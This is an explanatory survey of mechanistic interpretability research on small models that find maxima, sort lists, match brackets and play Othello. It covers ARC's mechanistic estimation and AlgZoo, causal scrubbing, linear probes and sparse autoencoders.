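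The strategies also work on longer lists. Running the model on every list of 20 numbers would take about 2⁷⁰ times as much computation as training GPT-3, a language model from 2020. The three-number strategy took less than two minutes and guaranteed 88.4 percent accuracy. It stays fast because the numbers still go no higher than 63, so the number of three-number combinations doesn't grow with the length of the list.

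### What blocked better proofs

The table of attention scores is the product of four matrices. Each matrix is close to a very simple one, and so is the product. But when Gross and colleagues simplified each matrix separately and assumed that the leftover errors combined in the worst possible way, the bound became useless.

Adding 32 errors of size 1 with random signs typically gives a total of about 6, while the worst case is 32. If the total feeds into two more sums of this kind, the typical error is about 180 and the worst case is about 33,000. Real errors mostly cancel, but a proof can't rely on this without showing why it happens, and Gross and colleagues suspect that there is often no short explanation. They also found no way to check the copying step that takes less computation than multiplying out its matrices.

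These problems arose in a model with one layer, one attention head and no MLP, on a task whose answer doesn't depend on the order of the list. Gross and colleagues chose the task as the simplest setting for testing whether one can reason about a model more efficiently than by brute force. They showed that it is possible, but acknowledge that the proofs gave no qualitatively new insight into the models. They suggest future work might replace the worst case with an estimate of the typical case.

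### Estimates instead of guarantees

Gabriel Wu (2024), in *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, had already set out to estimate how much probability a model that finds a maximum gives the right answer on average, without proving a bound. ARC, which funded the work by Gross and colleagues, has since defined an explanation as an estimate of this type.

ARC calls an estimate mechanistic if the analyst deduces it from the model's structure. Averaging a model's results on 1,000 random lists does not produce a mechanistic estimate, because the analyst has to assume that the untested lists resemble the tested ones. A mechanistic estimate can be poor. If a model chooses between ten positions, 10 percent is a mechanistic estimate of its accuracy that requires no analysis.

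ARC compares its estimates with random sampling because it ultimately wants to estimate how often an AI system would do something catastrophic. ARC's *Competing with sampling* explains that sampling is extremely slow when catastrophes are rare. ARC conjectures that, given suitable advice about a model's structure, some mechanistic method always does at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation. It calls this the matching sampling principle.

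### Two numbers, worked by hand

The smallest recurrent network that ARC works through in AlgZoo, which it released in January 2026, reads two numbers and names the position of the second-largest, which for two numbers is the smaller one. It has two hidden neurons and ten parameters, and it computes:

new hidden state = ReLU(W_hh × old hidden state + W_hi × next number)

logits = W_oh × final hidden state

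From its analysis of the trained network, ARC constructed a version by hand that is always right:

- W_hi = (1, −1)
- W_hh has rows (−1, 1) and (1, −1)
- W_oh has rows (1, −1) and (−1, 1)

The hidden state starts at (0, 0). With inputs (3, 1), the network proceeds as follows.

| Step | Before ReLU | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Read 3 | (3, −3) | Hidden state (3, 0) |
| Read 1 | (−3 + 1, 3 − 1) = (−2, 2) | Hidden state (0, 2) |
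| Compute logits | No ReLU | (0 − 2, 0 + 2) = (−2, 2) |

Positions are numbered from 0, so the larger logit is for position 1, which holds the smaller number. With inputs (1, 3), the logits are (2, −2) and the network outputs position 0.

This works for any pair. If the inputs are x₀ and x₁, the second hidden state is ReLU(x₁ − x₀, x₀ − x₁), so the logit for position 0 exceeds the logit for position 1 by 2(x₁ − x₀). The difference is positive exactly when x₀ is smaller.

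After a rescaling that doesn't affect its output, the trained network has weights with the same signs but different sizes. ReLU either passes a value through or replaces it with zero, so the difference between the logits is a linear function of the inputs as long as the same neurons stay active. The regions where this holds are six wedges that meet at the origin of the plane with axes x₀ and x₁. In four of them, the signs and relative sizes of the coefficients guarantee the right answer. The line x₀ = x₁ runs through the other two, where the network compares the inputs almost exactly. Its coefficients there match to within about one part in 2,048, so it can go wrong only when the two numbers are within about 0.05 percent of each other. ARC calculates an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the measured rate. Sampling would need tens of thousands of samples to reach this precision.

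ARC judges whether this counts as full understanding by using surprise accounting, which adds up how much luck the explanation assumes. Checking the signs of ten weights and the sizes of four adds 14 bits, and comparing the coefficients in four wedges adds 4 bits. The near-perfect matches in the other two wedges add 11 bits each, because a match to one part in 2,048 is as surprising as correctly guessing 11 coin tosses. The total is about 40 bits, and ARC thinks training plausibly used about as many bits of optimisation to select the network. If so, the explanation leaves nothing surprising, but the training figure is only a guess.

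### Three numbers and ten numbers

The next network reads three numbers and has four hidden neurons, 32 parameters and an accuracy of 98.5 percent. ARC used approximate symmetries between the network's regions to avoid checking them all, and produced an estimate about as efficient as sampling. ARC believes it more or less understands this network, though it is less sure than in the two-number case. It also used the analysis to build a better version by hand, with 99.99 percent accuracy.

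Checking regions one by one doesn't work for larger networks. At each step, each neuron is either active or zero. Two neurons over two steps have at most 16 combinations of these states, but 16 neurons over ten steps could in principle have 2¹⁶⁰. Most of these combinations never occur, but the number of regions still tends to grow exponentially with the number of steps. An explanation that checked one fact about each of a million regions would have about a million bits of surprise. At 32 bits per weight, the weights of a 432-parameter network contain fewer than 14,000 bits, and training cannot have used more bits of optimisation than that. Such an explanation would also take far more computation than sampling.

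The 432-parameter network has 16 hidden neurons, reads ten numbers, and is 95.3 percent accurate. ARC looked for groups of neurons that receive little input from the rest, and decoded five neurons. Neuron 2 adds up the previous values of neurons 2 and 4. Neuron 4 subtracts that sum from the latest number, and ReLU sets any negative result to zero. Together, they keep a running maximum. The table shows the five neurons' approximate values after the network reads 4, 9, 7, 2.

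| Neuron | Approximate content | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Largest number before the latest one | 9 |
| 4 | How far the latest number exceeds neuron 2 | 0 |
| 7 | Largest number so far, minus the latest | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| 6 | Largest number if the second-latest (7) is left out, minus the latest | 9 − 2 = 7 |
| 1 | Largest number if the third-latest (9) is left out, minus the latest | 7 − 2 = 5 |

Leaving a number out lowers the maximum only if that number was the largest. Neuron 1 is 2 below neuron 7 because leaving out the 9 lowers the maximum to 7, the second-largest number. ARC hand-built a network that computes all ten of these leave-one-out maxima, and it reached 99 percent accuracy.

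However, the hand-built network needs 22 hidden neurons and the trained one has only 16, so they can't work in quite the same way. Most of the 11 neurons that ARC has not decoded are densely connected to one another. ARC also hasn't accounted for the errors in its approximate descriptions of the decoded neurons. ARC understands part of the network but can't use that to derive the network's 95.3 percent accuracy.

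### Attempts since January 2026

ARC challenged others to find a mechanistic method that estimates this network's accuracy as efficiently as sampling does. The method has to work on average over many slightly altered versions of the network, so that a lucky guess can't win. As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published a solution.

Some readers made progress on describing the network. One found that the inputs to four neurons depend almost linearly on the largest and second-largest numbers so far (R² = 0.992), with coefficients that depend on how long ago the largest number appeared. Martin Keane found that accuracy rises to 100 percent when all inputs except the two largest are set to zero. Keane then recorded which neurons were active at each step on such inputs. Once this pattern is known, the remaining computation is linear and much easier to analyse. But both readers found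 their patterns by running the network, and the challenge requires deriving them from the weights.

ARC has made more progress on networks with random weights. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* describes a method that estimates the average output of a wide, untrained MLP without running the network, and does so more accurately than sampling. In June 2026, *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* (Hilton, Christiano and Wu, 2026) offered at least $100,000 in prizes for improvements. The second phase used networks 1,024 neurons wide and closed in October (AIcrowd, *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*). But an untrained network has no learned algorithm to discover. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal account by an ARC researcher, says that ARC doesn't fully understand any non-trivial case of finding structure in a network and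 using it to improve an estimate.

AI has helped ARC mainly by refuting its conjecture that some mechanistic method could always beat sampling by a definite margin. ARC had spent about a person-year on the idea. In December 2026, Hilton, Brownlie and colleagues reported in *On cumulative squared error for mechanistic estimators* that an internal OpenAI model had found a counterexample, which they verified with the proof checker Lean. The counterexample doesn't affect the weaker matching sampling principle.

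Hilton and colleagues now think it was a mistake to spend so much time on a formal problem that AI would probably soon be able to solve. The AlgZoo challenge is harder to give to an AI system because "mechanistic" has no formal definition. The stronger conjecture had appealed to ARC partly because beating sampling is a purely formal property, so AI systems could have searched for methods that do it.

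### Sorting

To sort a list, a model has to make a similar comparison many times. After it writes each number, it must find the smallest number in the list that is larger than the one it just wrote.

*Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* studied a one-layer model with two attention heads and no MLP, trained on lists of ten numbers between 0 and 50. For this model, the same two tables that Gross and colleagues used show that each number attends most to numbers slightly larger than itself, and that the heads copy what they attend to. Early in training, both heads copy overlapping ranges of numbers. Later, they divide the numbers between them, with or without weight decay.

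The result depends on the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted lists. When the researchers reduced the average gap from 4.7 to 2.2 by removing lists with large gaps, one head gradually stopped copying and began to lower the logits of the numbers it attended to. GPT-2 also has heads that suppress copying, but those make the model less confident, while this one makes the sorting model more confident. Longer lists also have smaller gaps, and doubling the length to 20 cuts the average gap to about 2.5.

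Gaps also matter in a larger model. In *Transformers Learn Two Competing Sorting Algorithms, and Only One Length-Generalizes*, Gatmiry, Henry and colleagues (2026) trained two-layer transformers with one head per layer and no information about position. The models learned to sort 16 different numbers perfectly. When the researchers removed the second attention layer, some models still sorted perfectly and others got almost no lists right, depending on their random starting weights.

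Models that needed both attention layers could sort much longer lists than they had trained on, while models that used only the first could not. Longer lists contain more numbers that are close together, which models using only the first layer have trouble telling apart. Many of the models that use both layers handle small gaps between numbers mainly in the first layer and larger gaps in the second. The first layer also seems to set an upper limit for the second layer's search. When the researchers forced the first layer to attend to a chosen number, the second usually attended to a number between the current one and the chosen one.

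One-stage models trained on lists of 32 answered only 89 percent correctly when the list was 32 consecutive numbers, compared with 100 percent for two-stage models. The chance of drawing such a list at random is about 10⁻³⁹. An estimate of accuracy on random lists could therefore be exact for both types of model without revealing this weakness in the one-stage models. ARC's standard covers a model's behaviour on a stated distribution of inputs, so it barely tests behaviour on inputs that almost never occur in that distribution.

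Small changes to the architecture or the starting weights also changed the result.

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Equal starting scales (0.010) in both layers | 26% of models are two-stage |
| Second layer's starting scale raised to 0.013 | 100% are two-stage |
| First layer's starting scale raised to 0.012 | None are two-stage |
| Numbers up to 64 instead of 512 | Nearly all are one-stage; at 512, most are two-stage |
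| Embedding width 80 instead of 32 | None are two-stage; at 32, all are |
| Two heads per layer | All are one-stage, but they sort longer lists correctly |

Four-layer models learned four types of solution, and the explanation for two-layer models did not fully apply to them. Training on longer lists made models better at small gaps but worse at large ones. On the related task of finding a minimum, the pattern reversed, and the one-stage models did better on longer lists. *Higher Embedding Dimension Creates a Stronger World Model* (2025) trained small transformers by reinforcement learning to sort lists by swapping neighbours, and links wider embeddings to a more faithful internal model of the task.

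Gatmiry and colleagues relied more on ablations and forced attention than on reading weights, and they present parts of their explanation as hypotheses. Adding one layer and giving each layer an MLP made it much harder to explain the model by reading its weights.

### Does useful understanding require this standard?

ARC argues that language models can easily find the second-largest number in a list, so anyone who hopes to understand a language model completely should first be able to explain a small network that does only this. It thinks ambitious researchers have spent too much effort on partly understanding very complex models and too little on fully understanding slightly complex ones.

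The argument is strong against expecting to explain every part of a language model soon, but it doesn't show that a language model's method for this task must be as hard to explain as an AlgZoo network's. AlgZoo networks have very few neurons, so training may have to fit several functions into each neuron. ARC's hand-built network has more neurons than the trained one and is much easier to understand.

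The proofs and ARC's estimates also need an exact description of the inputs. Gross and colleagues drew every list with equal probability, and AlgZoo's recurrent networks take numbers drawn from a normal distribution. Nobody can write down the distribution of questions people ask a chatbot. *A Mike's-Eye View* proposes using samples to learn about the inputs while still analysing the model mechanistically. For example, an analyst could estimate the mean of a normal distribution from samples, then calculate the model's average output from its weights. ARC has spent very little time on this so far.

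Researchers on the pragmatic side of this debate would object that a partial explanation can be useful even if it doesn't account for the model's accuracy. Someone who knows that a network keeps a running maximum can predict the effect of changing it, even if they can't explain the other 11 neurons. ARC also expects partial success could be useful, particularly for estimating the probability of rare behaviour. It describes its approach as ambitious and mechanistic, but perhaps not as interpretability, because an algorithm could produce an excellent estimate that no person understands.

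## Why do explanations of bracket-matching models break on new inputs?

An explanation of how a model works can fit the inputs it was derived from and fail on others, just as an estimate of a sorting model's accuracy on random lists may not hold for other lists. Modular addition has too few possible inputs to test this well. Bracket matching makes the test easy because researchers can generate strings that are longer, more deeply nested or differently arranged than the original ones.

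### Counting depth

A Dyck language is the set of strings in which every opening bracket has a matching closing bracket in the right order. With one type of bracket, a single counter can check a string. It goes up by one at each opening bracket and down by one at each closing bracket. The string is valid if the counter never drops below zero and ends at zero. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) gives one string that passes and one that fails:

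| String | Depth after each bracket | Valid? |
|---|---|---|
|(()) | 1, 0, 1, 2, 1, 0 | Yes |
|)(() | 1, 0, −1, 0, 1, 0 | No, because the depth drops below zero |

With several types of bracket, a model has to track both the depth and which unclosed bracket came last. The string "([)]" passes the counter test but is invalid, because the round bracket closes before the square one inside it.

Many studies train models to predict the next bracket instead of labelling whole strings as valid or invalid. *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026) explains that it is hard to design invalid strings that a model can't detect with some shortcut. Predicting the next bracket requires only valid strings, and at most one closing bracket is correct at any point.

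### Simplified models and unfamiliar strings

Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained two-layer transformers with one attention head per layer on 200,000 strings with 20 types of bracket, nested at most 10 deep. They scored the models on closing brackets at least ten positions after the opening brackets they match. Accuracy was nearly perfect on new arrangements of brackets but about 75 percent on more deeply nested strings.

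The models resembled an algorithm that people had already written by hand. The first head averages over the string so far, counting opening brackets as positive and closing brackets as negative, which reveals the depth. The second head searches for the latest opening bracket at the current depth. After "([]", the depth is 1 and the latest opening bracket at depth 1 is "(", so the next closing bracket has to be ")".

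To study the second head, Friedman and colleagues simplified its queries and keys, which are vectors with 32 entries each. One method, singular value decomposition (SVD), keeps only the few directions along which the vectors vary most. Another sorts the vectors into clusters and replaces each one with the centre of its cluster. Analysts often plot such simplified vectors to work out what a head does. Friedman and colleagues instead put them back into the model and checked whether its predictions changed.

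With only four directions, the simplified model matched nearly all of the original's predictions on arrangements that had appeared in training. On new arrangements, it often disagreed with the original, which was still almost always right. Clustering had the same problem. Even with eight directions, the simplified model failed at depths 11 and 12 in cases where the original succeeded. An analyst who relied on the simplified model would have predicted mistakes that the original doesn't make.

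In a third simplification, Friedman and colleagues gave all of the second head's attention to the position with the highest score. The simplified model matched the original well except on deeper strings, where it erred in the opposite direction and was slightly more accurate than the original.

The simplified models made errors on ordinary strings. Almost every random string has a new arrangement, and fresh strings from the training distribution gave nearly the same results as the longer new arrangements. The familiar arrangements were unusual in that none was longer than 30 tokens. Length can't be the only reason for the gap, though, because the simplified models also made errors on new arrangements of at most 32 tokens.

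Friedman and colleagues think the simplified vectors kept coarse information, such as whether a depth is odd or even, and lost some of the detail needed to tell depths apart. When the simplified head attended to the wrong position, that position was usually an even number of places away from the right one. Knowing odd from even may be enough on a short string with few candidates. SVD ranks directions by how much the vectors vary along them, but a direction with little variation can still matter for the answer.

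### The same test on computer code

Friedman and colleagues repeated the test on models that predict the next character of computer code. The models had four layers with four attention heads each and were trained on about 200,000 Java functions. The researchers simplified one head at a time, and in the most detailed comparison they reduced it from 64 directions to 16. The simplified models agreed with the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP and Go.

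However, no gap was visible on Java functions with deeper nesting. In the artificial strings, each pair of brackets has a random type, so the model has to find the exact partner. In code, the surrounding text also gives hints about which bracket comes next. The gap for closing brackets grew somewhat when Friedman and colleagues randomised the bracket types in the code and added more of them.

The gap also depended on the character being predicted. It was larger for closing brackets and for names that had appeared earlier in the function, and smaller for whitespace and Java keywords. In the worst case, simplifying a single head reduced agreement on repeated names to 75 percent in Java and to as little as 61 percent in another language. That head appears to be part of a circuit that continues repeated text.

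Friedman and colleagues suggest that gaps are larger on more "algorithmic" tasks, in which the model must use a particular feature in a precise, context-dependent way. When several nearby cues instead point to the same answer, a small error in one rarely changes the prediction.

A toy task can therefore make a method look worse than natural data does. Casper worried that toy tasks make interpretability methods look too good, but the predictions in bracket strings are largely the kind that SVD handles worst. Testing SVD only on brackets would underestimate how well it works on much of ordinary code. Its average on code alone could overstate how well it handles repeated names, because whitespace and keywords would hide those failures.

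The comparison between brackets and code isn't entirely fair, because Friedman and colleagues simplified the only head in the layer of the bracket models, while the code models had 15 other heads that could make up for the damage. An exact rule also doesn't guarantee a large gap. They tested SCAN, an artificial dataset in which a model translates instructions like "turn thrice" into commands. The gap was small on longer examples and absent on new combinations with "jump", a verb that appears only on its own in the original training data.

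### Many attention patterns solve the task

Friedman and colleagues started from a head that attended to the right bracket, but in *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that many successful models have no such head. They trained two-layer transformers on strings with two types of bracket, a depth of at most 4 and fewer than 28 brackets. The models were at least 97 percent accurate, but most did not attend mainly to the last open bracket.

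Wen and colleagues then worked out what perfect prediction at any length requires, assuming that the first layer passes on only the type and depth of each bracket. The contributions of two matching brackets to the second layer's attention output must cancel. After "([]", for example, the contributions of "[" and "]" add up to zero, and what remains depends on "(".

Many attention patterns allow this cancellation, including one that gives every position equal weight. Wen and colleagues forced models to attend equally to every position, and these models were more than 99 percent accurate. Their attention patterns contain no information about the task, so the rest of the network has to solve it.

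Wen and colleagues measured how much attention varies by training models from 40 random starting points and adding up the squared differences between their attention patterns on the same string. The average difference between two models was 2.20 with position information and 2.27 without it. Random patterns would differ by 2.85. When the researchers fixed the first layer so that it supplied only each bracket's type and depth, the average fell to 0.24, so the architecture can remove much of this variation.

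Wen and colleagues also proved that a single weight matrix can't reveal what a model does. Deleting different sets of weights from a large enough random transformer can produce two models that share any one chosen matrix but compute different things. The proof doesn't show that ordinary training produces such pairs, so the attention experiments are better evidence about real models. They criticize methods that inspect parts in isolation, and say this criticism doesn't contradict work that explains a whole circuit.

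Models in which matching brackets cancelled better were also generally more accurate on new inputs of 400 to 500 brackets, and adding a training penalty for poor cancellation improved accuracy. An analyst couldn't have seen this in a plot of attention.

The models of Friedman and colleagues attended to the right bracket, while those of Wen and colleagues mostly didn't, possibly because Friedman and colleagues used a harder task. In their proof, Wen and colleagues construct a solution whose MLP width grows with the square of the product of the number of bracket types and the maximum depth. Ignoring constant factors, that is 64 neurons for their own task and 40,000 for Friedman and colleagues' task, which had 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. The models of Friedman and colleagues had only 128 neurons per layer. A smaller construction may exist, but a small network probably has fewer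 ways to solve the harder task.

An explanation can be exact when the task is very simple. *Discovering Interpretable Algorithms by Decompiling Transformers to RASP* (2026) converts a one-layer model for brackets of a single type, nested at most two deep, into a short program. The program gave the same answers as the model in every test.

### A depth probe that stops working

Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, trained similar two-layer models on 20 types of bracket and used linear probes to predict the depth. On familiar strings, the probes' predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with the true depth. When the probes were fitted on strings of at most 64 tokens and tested on strings of at least 128, the correlation fell to 0.18. The models still got at least 99.4 percent of distant closing brackets right. They had trained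 on strings of up to 512 tokens, so the long strings were new only to the probes.

In these models, the second layer gave at least about 98 percent of its attention to the matching opening bracket. Blocking that connection reduced accuracy on distant brackets by 97 percentage points, while blocking a random connection reduced it by 1.4 points. Removing the depth direction from the residual stream had little or no effect.

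Sharma and colleagues' conclusion that the model encodes depth but doesn't use it for prediction is probably too strong. The probes read activations from the final layer, where the model may already have finished using depth to find the right bracket, so removing depth there could make it look irrelevant even if the model used it earlier. When the researchers removed probe directions from the queries and keys instead, attention to the matching bracket fell by 0.78 to 0.89 on a scale from 0 to 1.

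One model trained with a different random seed used its first layer to find the matching bracket. An explanation that placed this step in the second layer would have been wrong for this model, even though the model was about as accurate as the others.

### Causal scrubbing

Researchers can test all of an explanation's claims together instead of judging it by one component. Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* does this by replacing activations in every way that shouldn't matter if the explanation is correct. The replacements are activations from other real inputs instead of zeros or averages.

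Redwood's example is a three-layer transformer that labels strings of up to 40 round brackets as balanced or unbalanced, with 99.99 percent accuracy on random strings. The first hypothesis was that two attention heads check whether the string has equally many opening and closing brackets, and a third checks whether the depth ever drops below zero. (The model counts from right to left, which works just as well.) The test goes as follows:

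1. State which components matter and which property of the string each one represents.
2. Pick a string, for instance "(())".
3. Replace each counting head's output with its output on a random string that gives the same result on the counting test. Both "()()" and ")(" qualify, because they have equally many brackets of each kind.
4. Replace the depth head's output in the same way, using a string that gives the same result on the depth test.
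5. Take everything else that feeds into the answer from a random string.
6. Compare the model's answer with the correct label for "(())", and repeat with many other strings.

The score is 100 percent if the loss doesn't rise, and 0 percent if it rises as much as it does when the model's outputs are shuffled among the strings.

The first hypothesis scored 88 percent. It was wrong about strings like ")(" because the counting heads also check whether the first bracket is an opening one. Their output on ")(" is therefore evidence that the string is unbalanced, so when step 3 puts that output into "(())", it pushes the model toward the wrong answer. Adding this check to the hypothesis ruled out the swap and raised the score to 93 percent.

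| Hypothesis | Loss | Score | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two heads compare counts and one checks depth | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The counting heads also check the first bracket | 0.30 | 93% | 91% |
| The same, plus where the counting heads get their information | 0.55 | 88% | 87% |
| The second hypothesis, plus how the depth head checks each position | 0.97 | 77% | 85% |
| The same, with a better description of the first layer's attention | 0.68 | 84% | 88% |
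| All the details about counting and depth together | 1.22 | 72% | 82% |

More detailed hypotheses tend to score lower because they allow more replacements, and each replacement can expose a mistake. The scores are therefore hard to compare between explanations. Claiming only that the model's output depends on whether the string is balanced would score 100 percent without explaining anything.

A score of 72 percent also makes the explanation look better than it is. About 26 percent of the strings were balanced, so a model that always gave a 26 percent chance of "balanced" would have a loss of about 0.57, less than half of 1.22. The researchers agreed that they should have reported this comparison. They still considered the explanation meaningful, because the original model is very confident and its mistakes after resampling therefore add a lot to the loss.

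The results of causal scrubbing also depend on which strings the analyst uses. The classifier's training data included strings designed to fool other models, but Redwood ran these tests only on random strings. Many properties are correlated in random strings, so the first hypothesis could score 88 percent despite its mistake. A hypothesis could score well on random strings and still fail on strings built to separate those properties.

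### Brackets in language models

Language models seem to close brackets with a less tidy mechanism than small trained models do. *Failure by Interference* (2025) studied models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters and found many attention heads and neurons that make predictions independently. Some promote the right answer on a wide range of inputs, while others often promote a wrong one. Errors occur when the unreliable components outweigh the reliable ones. Strengthening five attention heads raised GPT-2 XL's accuracy from 0 to 100 percent on a task that required three closing brackets.

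*Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) reports a bracket-matching circuit of 26 heads and MLPs in Pythia-1B, which learned the skill from ordinary text and code. Early layers record which brackets are open, and later heads read which type to close. One of these later heads gives the matching bracket about 18 percent of its attention on average, compared with 98 percent in the small models.

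Ji and colleagues used artificial strings to identify the directions that encode the open brackets. Removing those directions lowered accuracy on new artificial strings from 61.4 to 14.8 percent, while removing the same number of random directions hardly changed it. In a separate test, they applied the same directions to brackets in natural contexts.

| Test strings | Closing brackets scored | Accuracy before removal | Accuracy after removal |
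|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial | 5,493 | 60.1% | 20.9% |
| Natural | 177 | 83.6% | 58.2% |

The explanation partly carried over to natural text, since accuracy there also fell by 25 percentage points. But the model still closed most natural brackets correctly, perhaps because it could use other cues, as the code models seemed to do. The size of the difference is uncertain because there were only 177 natural brackets.

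## Why do linear probes beat sparse autoencoders at reading a game board?

In a model that predicts Othello moves, a linear probe can read almost every square of the board from the model's activations. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) trained on the same activations often have no single direction that matches a given square. People hope SAEs will reveal variables that nobody has thought to look for. Othello is one of the few settings where researchers can check what an SAE has missed, because the rules determine what is on each of the 64 squares after every move.

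### A model trained on lists of moves

Othello starts with four discs in the centre of the board. Players take turns adding a disc of their own colour, and a move is legal only if it traps one or more opposing discs in a straight line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour. A disc can change colour many times in a game, so who placed it doesn't determine its current colour.

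In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained Othello-GPT, a transformer with 8 layers and about 25 million parameters, on 20 million Othello games of random legal moves. Each of the 60 playable squares is a token, and a game is a list of these tokens. The model received no information about the board, the piece colours or the rules. After training, its top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent before training.

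The model had not simply memorised games. Li and colleagues trained another copy only on games that began with three of the four possible opening moves. On games that began with the fourth, this copy's top prediction was illegal 0.02 percent of the time.

### Black and white, or mine and theirs

Li and colleagues then trained probes to predict whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong at least 20 percent of the time, not much better than the 27 percent error on a network with random weights. Nonlinear probes, which were small neural networks, reduced the error to 1.7 percent. Li and colleagues concluded that the model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form.

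Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used the same trained model but labeled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("theirs"), instead of by color. In their tests, linear probes reached about 75 percent accuracy with the black and white labels and 99.6 percent with the new ones. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports much the same accuracy and finds that a linear probe works even on a one-layer Othello model.

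Nanda explains in *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation* that the model labels discs as "mine" and "theirs" because it predicts moves for both players. A legal move always traps the opponent's discs between the player's own, so these labels let the model use one rule for both players instead of the two it would need with black and white.

An example with one square shows why this makes a linear probe fail. Suppose the model has a direction for square D4, and the activation along it is +1 if the disc is mine and −1 if it is theirs (the values are invented).

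| Player to move | Disc on D4 | Relative label | Value along the direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | Mine | +1 |
| Black | White | Theirs | −1 |
| White | Black | Theirs | −1 |
| White | White | Mine | +1 |

A black disc gives +1 half the time and −1 the other half, so no cutoff separates black from white. Giving the probe a second number for whose turn it is, say +1 for Black and −1 for White, doesn't help, because the disc's colour is the product of the two numbers and a linear classifier can only take a weighted sum of them. A nonlinear probe can approximate the product, which is why it succeeded where the linear probe failed.

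The example also explains why the linear probes did no worse. Whether a square is empty doesn't depend on whose turn it is, and an average of about 46 percent of squares are empty over a whole game. A probe that recognised every empty square and guessed the colour of every disc would be right about 73 percent of the time, which is close to the linear probes' accuracy.

Both teams also tested whether the model uses the board it represents. They edited the activations so that the probe's output changed for one square, then checked whether the model's predictions were legal on the changed board. Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in many small steps, while Nanda and colleagues added the probe's direction to the residual stream at each layer. Without an edit, the model's predictions for the changed board contained 2.72 errors on average. Adding the direction reduced this to 0.10, about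 the same as the more complicated method. Erasing a disc by adding the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors.

### What a probe can read without computing flips

A high accuracy is less impressive if a probe could get it from something simpler than the board. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes comparing every probe with a floor, which is how well a predictor does with some restricted part of the input, and a ceiling, which is the best that anything could do with the whole input. The probe's score is then the share of the gap it recovers:

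share recovered = (probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

For Othello, Garg's restricted predictor uses which player placed each disc but doesn't simulate the flips. It gets 80 percent of squares right, which sets the floor. The ceiling is 100 percent because the moves determine the board. A linear probe for black, white and empty got 74 percent, so its share of the gap between floor and ceiling is (0.74 − 0.80) / (1 − 0.80) = −0.30. A probe that scores below the floor gives no evidence that the model computes flips. The best linear probe that Li and colleagues trained also scored below this floor, at just under 80 percent.

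When squares are labeled mine, theirs or empty, the floor is about 81 percent and a linear probe gets 99 percent, which recovers 92 percent of the gap between the floor and perfect accuracy. The original claim that the model tracks the board therefore still holds, but a linear probe supports it only with these relative labels. Garg's nonlinear probe for black and white recovered only 45 percent of the gap, for an accuracy of about 89 percent. Li and colleagues reached 98 percent with theirs, so the lower figure probably reflects how Garg trained the probe.

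Garg also applied the method to published probes of language models, where the floor is the accuracy achievable from short strings of letters or words in the input. Some probes beat this floor. For example, probes trained to recognise true statements about the sizes of numbers also recognised correct Spanish translations 97 percent of the time, while the floor was at chance. But probes for a user's age, gender, education and wealth scored 94 to 98 percent from a chatbot's activations, and the words of the conversation alone were enough to score 92 to 98 percent. Researchers can define exactly what counts as computing the board in Othello, but nobody can define as precisely what counts as computing a user's education, and the ceiling there is also unknown.

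### Nine squares out of 180

The probes worked because people had supplied the right labels. In early 2024, a group of researchers tested whether an SAE could find the same variables without labels. They trained their own copy of Othello-GPT, then trained an SAE with 1,024 directions on its activations after layer 6. They counted a direction as matching the state of a square if its AUROC was above 0.9. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so 0.5 is chance.

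Probes passed this test for 180 of the 192 combinations of square and state (the other 12 were for the four central squares). The SAE passed it for 9, all of them for the empty state. That state is the easiest to detect, because a square is empty exactly when its token hasn't appeared in the list of moves.

Other researchers objected to the set-up on several grounds:

- **The layer was too late.** By layer 6 the model is close to choosing a move, so it may care more about which moves are legal than about individual squares.
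- **The SAE used tied weights.** It used the same matrix to detect its directions and to rebuild the activations from them, which can make an SAE worse.
- **There was too little training data.** The copy of Othello-GPT had seen 640,000 games instead of 20 million, and about 5 percent of its predictions were illegal. The SAE also seemed undertrained.

Using earlier layers and separate matrices raised the count from 9 to 33. Another team trained SAEs on the original Othello-GPT at layer 6 and got very similar results, so the model's quality probably wasn't the main problem.

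A more fundamental objection was that the analyst can't choose which units the model uses. An SAE might find those units and still fail a test for individual squares. One direction, for example, was strongly active when five neighbouring squares in a column were all white, and partly active when the same happened in the next column. This pattern is easy to understand, but finding it doesn't raise the SAE's score on that test.

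The group replied that this was part of what worried them. A model might contain some variables that people understand and others they don't. If an SAE finds many interpretable directions but misses the variables people care about, its output could be falsely reassuring.

### Coverage and reconstruction

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024) tested this on a larger scale in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*. They trained more than 500 SAEs each on Othello-GPT and a chess model with the same architecture. The chess model had trained on 16 million human games and predicted a legal move 99.8 percent of the time.

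They used two measures, both based on the F1 score. This combines precision (how often the property holds when the detector is on) and recall (how often the detector is on when the property holds):

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Coverage measures whether the SAE has one direction for each property, such as "there is a knight on f3". For each property, Karvonen and colleagues found the direction with the highest F1 score, counting a direction as on when its strength exceeded some fraction of its maximum. They averaged these best scores over the properties.

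Reconstruction measures how well the directions together reveal the board. First, 1,000 games were used to list the properties that each direction indicated with at least 95 percent precision. On another 1,000 games, a property was predicted to hold whenever any direction listed for it was on. The reconstruction score is the F1 score of the predicted board.

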